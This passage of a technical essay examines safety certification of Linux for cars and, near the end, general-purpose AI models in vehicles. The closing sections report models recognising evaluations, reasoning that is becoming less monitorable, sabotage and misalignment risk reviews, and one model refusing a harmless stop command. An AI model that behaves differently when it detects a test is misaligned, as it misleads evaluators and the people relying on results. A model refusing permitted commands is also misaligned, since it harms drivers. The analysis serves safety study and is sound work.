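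It also needs changes to the kernel. Stoppa wants the maintainers to accept tags on certain functions, extra hooks in important subsystems, and changes to some central data structures. Integrators who don't want the safety features can switch them off when they build the kernel. If the maintainers refuse, NVIDIA has to adapt its patches to every new version. NVIDIA was already doing this in December 2025, when the patches ran on version 6.18.

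### The same faults under each design

Carminati's experiments and the telltale example give a common basis for comparing the designs:

| Fault | Kernel's own features | Elektrobit | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver overwrites the safety program's data | The write succeeds, perhaps unnoticed | The supervisor blocks and reports it | The MMU blocks it if the driver runs in a lower context |
| One driver overwrites the data of another driver that the program needs | The write succeeds, perhaps unnoticed | The write succeeds, and the program must detect wrong inputs | The MMU blocks it if engineers have protected the second driver |
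| The program is late because of a first access to memory | The program must use and lock its memory in advance | The same precaution applies; health monitoring may detect a stall | The same precaution applies; a watchdog detects a missed deadline |
| Other programs use up the memory | Control groups can limit them | The hypervisor can detect that the safety program no longer runs | The program has a reserved pool |
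| An unprotected driver supplies an old picture | The program must detect it | The program must detect it | The program must detect it |

NVIDIA spent four years evaluating other companies' products before it developed its own. Stoppa makes two criticisms of designs that monitor the kernel from a hypervisor: each check has to leave the kernel, and the monitor can't detect failures inside the kernel's fastest parts. Elektrobit's design has both limitations to some extent. They matter most for functions that depend on a fast driver, such as a brake controller that reads a sensor every millisecond. They would matter little for an application that receives data less often and can check it.

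The telltale checker is closer to the second kind. Elektrobit's supervisor would protect its reference images and the comparison result, but the graphics driver could still supply an old picture. The carmaker could include a changing frame number in the picture and have the checker verify it. The checker would then detect a frozen picture without relying on the graphics driver, and the graphics code could stay QM.

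## What the certificates for Linux cover and what an update does to them

A carmaker that buys Linux for a safety function usually relies on a certificate from a company that has examined the supplier's evidence, rather than repeating the supplier's analysis of the kernel. Red Hat obtained such a certificate for its In-Vehicle Operating System in May 2025. Codethink published a safety assessment of its own Linux system, CTRL OS, the same month. The certification company exida examined both systems, but its assessment of CTRL OS mostly covered a plan, not a product as in Red Hat's case.

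### What an assessor examines

Assessors work mainly from documents and meetings. *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025) describes how exida assessed CTRL OS. The assessors selected the applicable IEC 61508 requirements, grouped them by objective, and defined what they expected to see for each objective. They then met Codethink's teams, reviewed procedures and work products, and marked every requirement as covered or not applicable. The method is meant to make different assessors' results comparable, and it does not require assessors to run the software.

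ISO 26262 requires assessors to be independent of the development team, but even at ASIL D they can come from another department of the same company. Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux* goes further than the standard, saying that an independent body has to certify a system before anyone can claim that it meets a standard such as ISO 26262. An outside certificate is still useful to a carmaker, which usually cannot inspect a supplier's internal records.

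How useful it is depends on what the assessor judged:

| Subject | Main evidence | Linux example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Plans, procedures, roles and samples of records | CTRL OS baseline assessment, 2025 | Whether the finished product meets its requirements |
| Concept | An architecture and the argument for it | Red Hat's mixed-criticality certificate, January 2025 | Whether the code follows the concept |
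| Component | Requirements, code, tests and safety manual of one version | Red Hat's mathematics library, 2024, and operating system, 2025 | Whether the car meets the assumptions of use |
| Complete system | Hazards, safety goals and the integrated hardware and software | Each carmaker's own work | Hazards that the engineers did not think of |

Press releases tend to blur these differences. In January 2025 Red Hat announced a "functional safety certification of mixed criticality". Four months later, exida's Jonathan Moore called the document his company had issued that January a "concept certificate". TÜV Süd was also judging a concept when it found NVIDIA's design suitable in principle for ASIL B.

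### Red Hat's three certificates

Red Hat announced in 2021 that it would work with exida on a Linux system for cars that could keep its safety certificates through continuous updates. Red Hat began with a small component, libm, the library that calculates functions such as sines and square roots. In June 2024 it reported an ASIL B certificate for libm.

The math library, libm, was a sensible place to start because testers can check its results against mathematically correct answers, such as the value of a square root. They have no such independent reference for most of the kernel. The library also doesn't control devices or schedule other programs. Because of these differences, success with libm is weak evidence of how the rest of Linux would fare.

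The January 2025 certificate covered a harder case, in which ASIL B and QM applications run on one chip under one kernel. The certificate for the operating system itself followed in May. The Shape of Code quotes exida as describing the system as "capable for use in ASIL B applications". The system is a safety element out of context, so exida did not assess any function of a particular car.

The certificate comes with many conditions, which Red Hat describes in its product overview and in its account of mixed criticality:

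- **Hardware.** Red Hat lists two supported chips, the Renesas R-Car S4 and the Qualcomm SA8775, but marks only the Renesas chip as within the safety scope. In May 2025 Red Hat had said that a Qualcomm device would follow closely.
- **Covered parts.** In the kernel, the scope includes memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and the drivers that come with the kernel. Outside the kernel, it includes systemd, the message service dbus-broker, the container tool Podman and part of the C library.
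- **Binaries.** Carmakers must use the packages that Red Hat has compiled and signed. They cannot build the system from source.
- **Applications.** Programmers must build safety-related code on the system itself with Red Hat's qualified compiler. They may call only the covered library functions, and a compiler plug-in helps them keep to this rule.
- **Other companies' drivers.** Partners have to certify any driver from outside the kernel source to ASIL B or higher.
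- **Watchdog.** An external ASIL B hardware watchdog serves as the final safeguard.

The condition on binaries removes much of the usual benefit of open source. The licence lets a carmaker change and recompile the kernel, but the result is no longer the software that exida assessed. The watchdog shows that Red Hat, like ELISA, does not rely on Linux alone to bring the car to a safe state.

Red Hat bases its kernel on Linux 5.14 but has copied in a lot of code from the 6 series, so a carmaker cannot judge this kernel by the record of the original 5.14.

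Red Hat supports the claim that QM software does not interfere with safety functions partly through tests. For memory, it fuzzes every system call that the QM side can make, sending large numbers of unusual or malformed requests to a kernel built with KASAN, a tool that detects many invalid memory accesses. For timing, it measures the delays of safety-related programs while a standard suite of system call tests stresses the QM side.

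These tests address a realistic danger, a QM program that triggers a kernel bug. They are less suited to bugs that start elsewhere, such as in a driver whose device sends unexpected data. KASAN also changes the kernel's layout and timing, so the fuzzed kernel differs from the one in the car. Red Hat combines the fuzzing with other measures, including the watchdog and the analysis of the remaining code.

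### How far to trust exida's judgement

A reader of The Shape of Code who had worked on a certified application of about 10,000 lines wrote that his first thought about an ASIL B Linux was "it's a joke". He wanted to know how Red Hat had met strict coding rules and fully unit-tested the code. He admitted that he was no expert and that his suspicions were unfounded.

Red Hat departed from the ordinary route by using the software part of ISO 26262 as a framework for the assessment and aligning its approach with ISO/PAS 8926, the specification for software that already exists. Software that breaks a coding rule can therefore still be certified, but the supplier has to explain why the breach is acceptable. This partly answers the reader's questions, which are still worth checking against the assessment report.

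Derek Jones, who writes the blog, replied that companies would start with modest certificates and that competition would push them to do better. This could happen, since a certificate is partly a sales tool. But suppliers choose and pay their assessors, so competition could just as well lead them to pick the assessor who is easiest to satisfy.

Red Hat says it developed its approach "in collaboration with exida", so exida helped to shape the method it later judged. exida also trained many of Red Hat's developers in functional safety. Moore praised Red Hat in all three announcements and Codethink in Codethink's announcement, and he said exida's accreditation is "widely regarded as the toughest in the world". This doesn't mean that exida's conclusions are wrong, but it makes a published report more valuable than the certificate alone, because other engineers can check the reasoning.

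### Release and use

Red Hat planned the full release for the third quarter of 2025. According to Red Hat, General Motors has chosen the system as the basis for its next computing platform. It is less clear whether Nissan has also committed to it. In a subheading of its May announcement on Business Wire, Red Hat (2026) wrote that Nissan "selects" the system for its next central computer, but on its own website it describes the same project as including an "evaluation" of the system.

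In October 2026, Red Hat announced that it was working with Ferrous Systems on a safety-qualified version of the Rust language so that developers can also use it to write safety-related applications. None of these announcements names a safety function that the system performs in a car already on sale.

### Codethink's baseline assessment

Codethink's case rests on the Trustable Software Framework, which it released as open source in February 2025 and now leads as an Eclipse project. The framework organises a safety case as a set of linked statements:

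1. Engineers write down an "expectation", which is roughly a requirement. One might be that a critical program gets processor time by its deadline.
2. They link the expectation to the code, tests and reviews that support it.
3. They give the evidence a confidence score, which appears in a report for the whole system.
4. When somebody changes a linked item, the expectations that depend on it lose their valid status until somebody reviews them.

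For CTRL OS, Codethink derives the expectations from high-level safety functions and the results of STPA. Some of these expectations are assumptions of use that applications have to meet. Codethink keeps everything, including the safety manual, in one version control system. It has replaced the standard's sequence of stages with a continuous cycle.

exida's assessors met Codethink's teams in Manchester in August 2023 and in Munich in February 2024 and February 2025. They based their report mainly on a snapshot of the documentation from 12 February 2025. They concluded that "the activities planned for CTRL OS" met exida's expectations for a baseline safety case, and that the process met the relevant requirements of IEC 61508 at SIL 3.

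exida accepted that kernel developers set the coding rules for the kernel. It also counted three layers of review: by the upstream maintainers, by the maintainers of the Freedesktop SDK (a shared base of Linux components) and by Codethink. SIL2LinuxMP had hoped for years that an assessor would accept this kind of evidence about the kernel's development process.

But exida accepted it only as part of a plan. The report gives no hardware or software version numbers, because they were "not relevant" to an assessment of this type. The assessors found the planned tests suitable but did not assess specific test results or confidence scores. Codethink still had to complete the process and submit the result for a final assessment to show that CTRL OS is capable of use at SIL 3 or ASIL D.

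In its announcement, Codethink (2025) claimed more for the assessment than exida did in its own summary. Codethink said that the assessment "validates" its safety argument for systems up to SIL 3 and ASIL D and confirms that its approach meets the expectations of both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. According to exida's summary, the assessors worked to IEC 61508, and experts in ISO 26262 made sure that the activities were compatible with the car industry's additional requirements. Codethink has also announced an assessment of the framework itself.

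### What exactly is suitable up to SIL 3?

Paul Sherwood, Codethink's chairman, invited comments on the System Safety mailing list. Peter Ladkin, who had earlier written with Littlewood on statistical evidence for software, congratulated him but could not work out what exida was claiming. Ladkin set out his argument in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* (2025).

In IEC 61508, a SIL belongs to a safety function, which keeps the risk of a particular operation acceptable, for example by stopping a chemical reactor from bursting. The SIL limits how often that function may fail. Software by itself cannot cause physical harm, so it has no SIL. It has a systematic capability, rated from 1 to 4, which it takes from the safety function it helps to perform. CTRL OS is generic software that isn't tied to a particular system, such as a reactor or a car, so it has no safety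 function from which to take a rating. Ladkin therefore asked what CTRL OS was supposed to be suitable for, up to SIL 3.

Sherwood answered that, as he understood exida's position, CTRL OS "is a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage". Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a mechanism detects. The answer makes sense for software that supervises other software, but Sherwood did not specify which failures he meant. He also pointed out that people in the car industry certify software out of context to ASIL B all the time, and then combine two such components and call the result ASIL D. Ladkin replied that one can get confused by taking "some of the nonsense seriously".

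exida's report contains a better answer than the one Sherwood gave. It limits the scope to four features of CTRL OS:

- real-time scheduling of critical processes
- detecting when a critical process uses more processor time than its budget allows
- detecting when a critical process misses a deadline
- terminating processes

IEC 61508 defines systematic capability for a specified function of a component that is used as its safety manual instructs. A supplier can therefore claim systematic capability for generic software by specifying particular functions, but the claim covers only those functions. Ladkin's view that such a claim is impossible looks too strict.

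In the telltale checker, CTRL OS could detect that the picture check was late and stop the program, and the watchdog would then blank the screen. But none of the four features covers a device driver that overwrites the result of the check while every program meets its deadline. Stopping a program is also safe only if the vehicle can do without it, which may not be true of the driverless trucks of Torc Robotics, which praised CTRL OS in Codethink's announcement.

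Derek Jones found the report "somewhat impenetrable", and exida's reports on flowmeters and pressure transmitters no better. He asked whether the main message was just that Codethink had passed. Ladkin disagreed about the instrument reports, because exida states on their second page exactly which requirements it certifies the device for. This is easier to do for a flowmeter, which does the same job in every plant, than for an operating system, which does thousands of things, with each car depending on a different selection of them.

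### What an integrator can reuse

Ladkin then considered the case of a company whose own safety software needs some of the functions that CTRL OS provides. The company could write them itself or use CTRL OS, and Sherwood's answer did not help it decide which would be cheaper or better. If it used CTRL OS, its assessor would want evidence that the whole product, including CTRL OS, had been developed under the required process and had the more than 50 documents that IEC 61508 requires for software. Ladkin believed that Codethink had not worked that way.

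Sherwood disputed this reading of the record. He wrote that Codethink would continue to satisfy its assessors and help customers satisfy theirs, but was aiming for "defensible safety", which must take precedence over "blind compliance". exida's report partly supports him. It lists about 100 pages of Codethink's documentation, including a safety manual, test specifications and a requirements procedure. But an integrator's assessor would also ask for test results on a particular chip, which exida had not yet examined.

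The computer scientist Martyn Thomas asked whether most of an assessment could be reused when the same operating system serves a different safety function. Ladkin thought it could in principle, if engineers were willing to give software a numerical failure rate. They could then divide the failure rate that the SIL allows among the hardware, the operating system and the application.

For example, a SIL 3 function must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. If engineers allow the hardware half of this rate and give the operating system a fifth of the rest, the operating system may cause one such failure in 100 million hours. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours. Once someone had produced this evidence, any later function with the same allowance could reuse it if it used the operating system in the same way.

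Ladkin concedes that nobody can dependably assess software against such a figure. Assessors can instead say that the developers followed certain practices and that people currently think these practices improve dependability. He thinks most of the historical evidence for that belief is missing. This applies equally to Red Hat's certificate, Codethink's assessment and competing products such as QNX.

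### Public reports and private manuals

Codethink has published exida's report on CTRL OS in full, although exida marked every page as confidential. Sherwood (2025), in *It's raining Linux certifications*, noted that Red Hat's certificate and assessment report are also public, on exida's website. After looking into Red Hat's work, Jones wrote that the company seemed to have done a lot and to be planning more. He later noticed that exida's report lists the kernel's interface documentation among its sources but never refers to it in the text.

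Red Hat provides its safety guidance, which contains the assumptions of use, to customers. Outsiders can therefore read exida's conclusions about the system but not necessarily all the conditions under which they hold. Carmakers still comparing products most need the full list, because each condition may require extra hardware or work.

Carmakers can use Eclipse S-CORE's software on different operating systems, so the project has to pass on the conditions that come with each one. In a draft of its *Assumptions of Use* for QNX, the first entry is just "see QNX OsSafetyManual". The second is marked as not relevant because S-CORE has no target hardware, and is followed by "more to come". S-CORE explains that teams with access to the QNX manual can link their designs to the entries. Contributors without access cannot tell what they must comply with.

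For operating systems in general, Eclipse S-CORE's *Generic Assumptions of Use* avoids the secrecy but is very broad. The project labels all five of its rules ASIL B:

| Rule | What an integrator needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| No process requests root (administrator) privileges | The code and the system's configuration |
| Safety-related software uses only "safe" operating system functions | A list of those functions |
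| Components use only the operating system's public interface | A definition of the public interface |
| Components should prefer the C++ library to the C library | An agreement on when the C library is necessary |
| Components use only the privileges that are indispensable | A design that states what each component has to do |

An integrator can check the first rule with a fairly simple search. The second depends entirely on the operating system. S-CORE suggests consulting the supplier's list and gives QNX as an example. Red Hat has such a list for its own system and a compiler plug-in that helps enforce it. A kernel downloaded from the Linux project has no supplier and no list, so a programmer could claim to follow the rule no matter which functions the program used.

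A certificate is of little help to an integrator who cannot check its assumptions of use. It holds only if the integrator meets those assumptions, and without a check the safety case has no evidence of that. The work that the supplier left out still has to be done, but nobody has described it.

Rules are much easier to check when they are written for a specific function. For example, "only indispensable privileges" could become "the telltale checker may read the display memory and signal the safety manager, and may open no other device or connection". A tester can then try to open another device and see whether the kernel refuses. However, someone has to write such a rule for each component, and S-CORE cannot do so for applications that do not exist yet.

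### Tracing the effects of a fix

All of these conditions apply to one version. According to Red Hat, a functional safety certificate covers a specific software configuration on specific hardware, and a security fix requires recertification.

Under ISO 26262, engineers first carry out an impact analysis to find out what a change could affect. For a fix to the kernel's networking code, they would work through questions like these:

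1. Is the changed code in the car's kernel at all? If the configuration leaves it out, they record this and stop.
2. Does a safety function use the code, or must the code merely not disturb one?
3. Which requirements, tests and assumptions of use are linked to the code?
4. Do the linked tests still pass, and are the measured delays still short enough?
5. Does the argument for freedom from interference still hold? A fix that adds a new write to memory may invalidate it, even in code that no safety function uses.
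6. Does the certificate still apply, or does the assessor have to look at the change?

The third question is easier to answer when the traces are good. exida noted that Codethink's framework tracks links from requirements forward to the evidence, while links in the opposite direction exist only in the version control system. An impact analysis starts from changed code, so it often needs the links that lead back to the requirements. The Linux kernel's requirements are largely unwritten, so engineers have to work out many of them from the code.

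The number of fixes makes this a permanent job. The 5.4 kernel, for example, still had 1,539 known vulnerabilities when its support ended. That figure needs some interpretation, because since 2024 the kernel developers have assigned the official vulnerability numbers themselves, and they assign one to almost any fix that might conceivably affect security.

Many of the vulnerabilities would also be in code that a car does not contain. NVIDIA assumed in its cost estimate that a product uses about 5% of the kernel's lines. If the 1,539 vulnerabilities were spread evenly over the code, about 77 would be in such a product. The true number could be much higher, because the product keeps the core code that every machine runs, and more people look for flaws there. Someone also has to examine all 1,539 to find which ones matter.

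### Continuous certification

Red Hat says that certifying something as complex as a car's operating system traditionally takes three to five years, and that certifying even a small configuration change can take "the better part of a year". If each update took nine months to certify, a car that lasts 15 years could receive at most 20, and each fix would arrive long after attackers could read about the flaw.

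Red Hat wants to replace this with what it calls continuous certification, in which the assessment is part of the process that produces updates. It expects this to require a lot of engineering and possibly changes to how companies certify products under ISO 26262.

exida's report on CTRL OS shows one way to do it. The assessors examined how Codethink handles changes. Every change needs a review and has to pass automatic tests before it enters the product, and engineers record its effects. Because exida was satisfied with this procedure, modified versions of CTRL OS "don't require reassessment". exida checks at later surveillance audits whether Codethink has followed the procedure.

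This makes quick updates possible, but it changes what a carmaker relies on. An assessor will have examined the product's evidence for the first version that passes a final assessment. For later updates, the carmaker relies on the supplier's impact analysis and on an audit that may come months after the update has reached the cars. If Codethink overlooked an effect on a deadline, exida might discover this at the audit, or not at all if the audit sampled other changes.

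The assurance therefore depends on process even more than the original certificate did. That seems reasonable for small fixes with good tests. It is riskier for changes to the scheduler or the compiler, where a few changed lines can affect the rest of the system. A supplier could agree with its assessor to submit such changes separately.

In May 2025 Red Hat said its new certificate achieved its goal of a continuously certified Linux. The first certificate alone could not show this, because it depends on whether exida keeps the certificate valid through a long series of updates, and on how soon after each security fix carmakers receive a version they may use for safety functions. Red Hat includes "continuous safety certification support" in its subscription and promises regular security patches, but it has given no figures for the delay. In November 2025, Red Hat's *ISO 26262 ASIL B* page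 for the system still listed only the mathematics library and mixed criticality.

Even a perfect system of this kind covers only the supplier's part. The carmaker has its own safety case, with its own applications and timing measurements, and has to do another impact analysis for every update it installs. If an update adds an assumption of use, the carmaker has to make sure cars already on the road meet it.

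### A frozen kernel or a patched one

A carmaker could avoid this work by keeping the version that the assessor examined. All the test results would still apply, and the hours of operation would accumulate for exactly the same software, which is the best basis for claiming reliability. But the software would become less secure as more of its flaws became known and went unfixed.

ISO 26262 does not cover attackers, so a newly discovered vulnerability does not necessarily contradict a functional safety certificate. But a carmaker cannot treat safety and security separately, because an attacker who takes control of the kernel can switch off every protection the safety case relies on. UN Regulation No. 155 also requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks in cars they have already sold. Some security flaws are also bugs that could cause a failure without any attacker.

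Suppliers handle updates differently. Red Hat keeps an old base version and copies selected fixes and features into it, which limits how much changes at once but requires people who can adapt new code to an old kernel. Codethink makes changes on a single main line of its product, and customers take either the latest version or a tagged release. They get upstream fixes more directly, but also more unrelated changes to analyse. Elektrobit aims to avoid this choice with a design that leaves the kernel unqualified.

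Carmakers can also reduce the number of fixes they need by leaving out network protocols and drivers that the car does not use, and by isolating the computer with the safety function from the internet connection. A flaw in code that no attacker can reach may wait for the next planned update if it cannot cause a failure by accident.

Red Hat's system supports two copies of the software, so a car can return to the previous version if an update fails. The previous version is tested and certified, but it still has the flaw that the update was meant to fix. The carmaker therefore has to decide in advance how long a car may run the old version and which functions to switch off in the meantime.

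## How far the Linux case carries over to general-purpose AI models

Carmakers now face a similar problem with general-purpose AI models, which are also large components that were not built for cars. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, learn from a huge body of text and can then do many different tasks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) lists proposed uses in cars, from voice recognition for entertainment to turning a spoken command into steering.

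They treat the model as an off-the-shelf component. The carmaker has no say in the training data or the training decisions, and the developer has no particular car in view. They therefore separate "upstream" assurance, which concerns the model itself, from "downstream" assurance, which concerns the model in one vehicle. That is a comparison with bought-in software in general. The narrower comparison with Linux is an inference from the two cases, and it goes like this:

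1. Linux is a large general-purpose component. Its developers had no requirements for any one safety use, nobody can review it in full, it changes often, and other companies put it into systems its developers do not know.
2. Assessors have nevertheless accepted Linux for some safety uses, on the strength of particular arguments.
3. General-purpose AI models match the description in the first premise.
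4. The same arguments should therefore work for models.

The third premise is roughly true, although the kernel changes through many small patches, whereas a new model may replace every weight in the old one at once. The conclusion is much less certain, because the arguments for Linux also rely on properties that the first premise leaves out.

### A model that advises drivers on a warning

Suppose a red brake warning light comes on and the driver asks the car's AI assistant whether it is safe to drive home. The parking brake may still be on, or the brake fluid may be low and the brakes about to fail. The hazard is that the assistant tells the driver to keep driving when the car should stop.

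The comparison with Linux is strained when a model gives bad advice, because the model may be running as its developers intended, on hardware that works correctly. ISO 26262 does not cover harm that occurs without a malfunction, which falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. Even a complete functional safety case would therefore leave out much of the danger.

**Wide use.** Many millions of people use these models, but a driver who gets bad advice and reaches home safely will not report it. To count as evidence, a record of use would also have to come from the same model, with the same instructions and vehicle data. However, a carmaker can build its own record far faster for a model than for a kernel. By the statistical rule used for failure-free operation, 30,000 realistic conversations without a dangerous answer would support a rate of dangerous answers below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.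 Computers could run those conversations in a day or so, if someone can judge the answers.

Evaluators already use a modest form of the argument. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that assesses AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR would have been less confident in the report's conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. A few weeks of use can reveal obvious failures, but would probably not reveal a handful of bad answers about brakes.

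Anyone can read the kernel's patches and reviews, while the largest AI developers keep most of their training process private. Even a full and careful record of that process might not help much in predicting how a model will answer. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that further training on seemingly harmless data can have entirely unintended effects on a model.

The carmaker could limit the model's role by having a separate, simple program display a fixed instruction from the owner's manual whenever the red light comes on, and letting the model only explain it. The safety requirement then falls on the simple program, as it does with the telltale checker. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a more general version, in which engineers write formal specifications and generate a monitor from them. The monitor checks the AI component's output while the system runs and can trigger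 a safe state. This works well for outputs with clear limits, such as a speed, but poorly for free text, because a simple rule would not catch an answer like "you should be fine as far as the next exit". A second model could check the answers, but it would need a safety case too, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

**Requirements written afterwards.** The requirement "For any red warning, the answer shall tell the driver to stop as soon as it is safe" comes from brake engineers and the manual, so it has the independent source that ELISA's requirements for /dev/mem lacked. Showing that the model meets it is harder, because drivers can ask in endless ways. Code coverage doesn't help, because one question may exercise nearly all the code that runs the model, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on its learned numbers and hardly at all on which lines run.

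The isolation argument carries over best. If the assistant runs in its own virtual machine with no connection to the brakes, its faults cannot disturb them. But isolation does not protect the driver from bad advice, which arrives through the channel the designers intended. The model also has no dependable internal boundaries. The same learned numbers help to answer questions about brakes and about restaurants, so engineers cannot pick out a safety-related part as they can in the kernel.

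### A test with spoken driving commands

Feakins and colleagues also tested a design with much less isolation. Talk2Drive is an open-source system that lets people control a vehicle by voice:

1. A speech recognition program turns the driver's words into text.
2. A language model interprets the text with the help of a prompt written for the driving situation.
3. The model's answer becomes an executable command, which operates the vehicle.

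In one comparison, GPT 3.5 Turbo, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 each received the same 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. One model refused when told to stop. Training models to refuse harmful requests sometimes makes them refuse harmless ones too, which is annoying in a chat window but could be dangerous in a car.

Response times ranged from under 0.1 seconds to many seconds, so the slower models were useless for steering. The models' commands also contained consistent errors.

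The researchers meant to show that such failures exist, and 30 commands per model cannot show how often they happen. Newer models have replaced all four and may well do better, but the design problem would remain because nothing in the three steps checks the command independently. The researchers tried to write a safety argument for the design but had to leave parts of it incomplete, including the part about a monitor.

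### The car industry's specification for AI

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the AI system and its models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while the complete vehicle function and all ordinary components stay under ISO 26262. For the assistant, the language model would fall under ISO/PAS 8800, and the program that displays the fixed instruction would fall under ISO 26262.

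*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes an iterative process in which developers begin with a safety argument and safety requirements for the AI, then manage the data and develop the model. They derive the requirements from sources including the vehicle's safety requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation.

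A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can write its requirements before it collects and prepares the training data. If it buys a general-purpose model, someone else has already done that data work before the carmaker has written any requirements. Carmakers face the same difficulty when they apply ISO 26262 to the Linux kernel.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI, such as error rates. It argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

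The specification also deals only briefly with value alignment, which it defines as behaviour in line with human values and what people intend the system to do. Feakins and colleagues discuss five methods it suggests: adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. A carmaker can do some of these itself. Value specification may amount to written instructions telling the model how to behave, and Feakins and colleagues repeat a comparison of this to a fox guarding a henhouse. Reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements of its answers, takes a lot of resources, and the model's developer usually does it.

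As a thought experiment, the ISO/PAS 8926 grid for existing software can be applied to a large AI model, which would almost certainly fall into the worst class for complexity. If the developer disclosed enough to show an acceptable process, the result would be Class II, as for Linux. Without that disclosure, the model would not be recommended for use.

### What the supplier owes the carmaker

Unlike the kernel, most leading models have a supplier that employs the developers and could sign a development interface agreement, which makes them easier to deal with in this respect.

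The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them. Under Article 53, this documentation must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The minimum contents, listed in an annex, include the model's intended tasks, the form of its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and information about its training data. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

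This documentation could be a starting point for assumptions of use, but it is not a safety manual. The Act does not require the provider to state how often the model gives dangerous advice about brakes, and the provider could hardly know. Unless someone defines which outputs are safety-related, an assumption such as "the integrator shall check all safety-related output" would help as little as S-CORE's rule about "safe" functions.

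The Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars covered by EU type-approval law, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules under that law. A carmaker therefore cannot rely on the Act to make the provider hand over safety evidence for a vehicle, and would have to negotiate for it.

### Tracing a fault and knowing what is correct

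When Paoloni found that a kernel function ignored an error, he could point to the line, change it and explain the effect. Nobody can do this when an AI model gives a bad answer about brakes, because the answer results from billions of learned numbers. Feakins and colleagues judge that attempts to interpret models from the inside have had limited success so far.

Impact analysis doesn't work for these models because a change can't be traced to specific lines of code. Retraining can affect any answer, so the carmaker has to run all its tests again. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calls for repeated certification over a model's lifetime and says that limited transparency makes auditing and tracing harder. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a carmaker can at least stay on one version for as long as it likes.

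Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the closest thing they have to a readable trace. It is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

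A tester also needs to know which result is correct. POSIX and the manual pages are incomplete, but they describe what many calls should return. A model can accept and return almost any text, and no document describes the right answer for each input. The brake question is an easy case because the car's manual has an answer. If the driver adds that there is a child with a fever in the back and no telephone signal, even brake engineers might disagree about what the assistant should say.

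### When the component recognises the test

A kernel may behave differently in testing than on the road because the load or timing differs, as the variation in its execution paths shows. Engineers can make the test conditions more like those on the road. An AI model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, which is harder to correct.

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

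The 96% figure shows only that the model raised the possibility, not that it then behaved better than it would have in use. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

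Even a modest effect could make the assistant's test statistics misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gives dangerous advice in one of 1,000 real conversations but in only one of 100,000 that look like tests. A run of 30,000 test conversations would then have a 74% chance of containing no dangerous answer. In that case, the carmaker would claim a rate below one in 10,000, when the true rate is ten times that figure.

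A model probably has little reason to answer a routine question about a warning light differently in a test than in normal use, and a carmaker could make the tests more realistic by using recorded questions from real drivers. Different behaviour in tests is a more serious problem for a model that acts by itself over long periods. This has happened before with car software, when Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to cut emissions under test conditions, but in that case investigators could find the code responsible.

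### An argument that expires

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much like a safety case. It breaks down its argument about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, into numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. This claim applies evidence from the use of one version to the next, which proven-in-use rules would not allow for a kernel. Anthropic also lists weaknesses, including that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

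Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

This argument is reasonable but holds only until the component improves. METR had already relied on limited capabilities a year before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and had to re-examine that premise for much stronger models. On the related risk that AI might greatly accelerate AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had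 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

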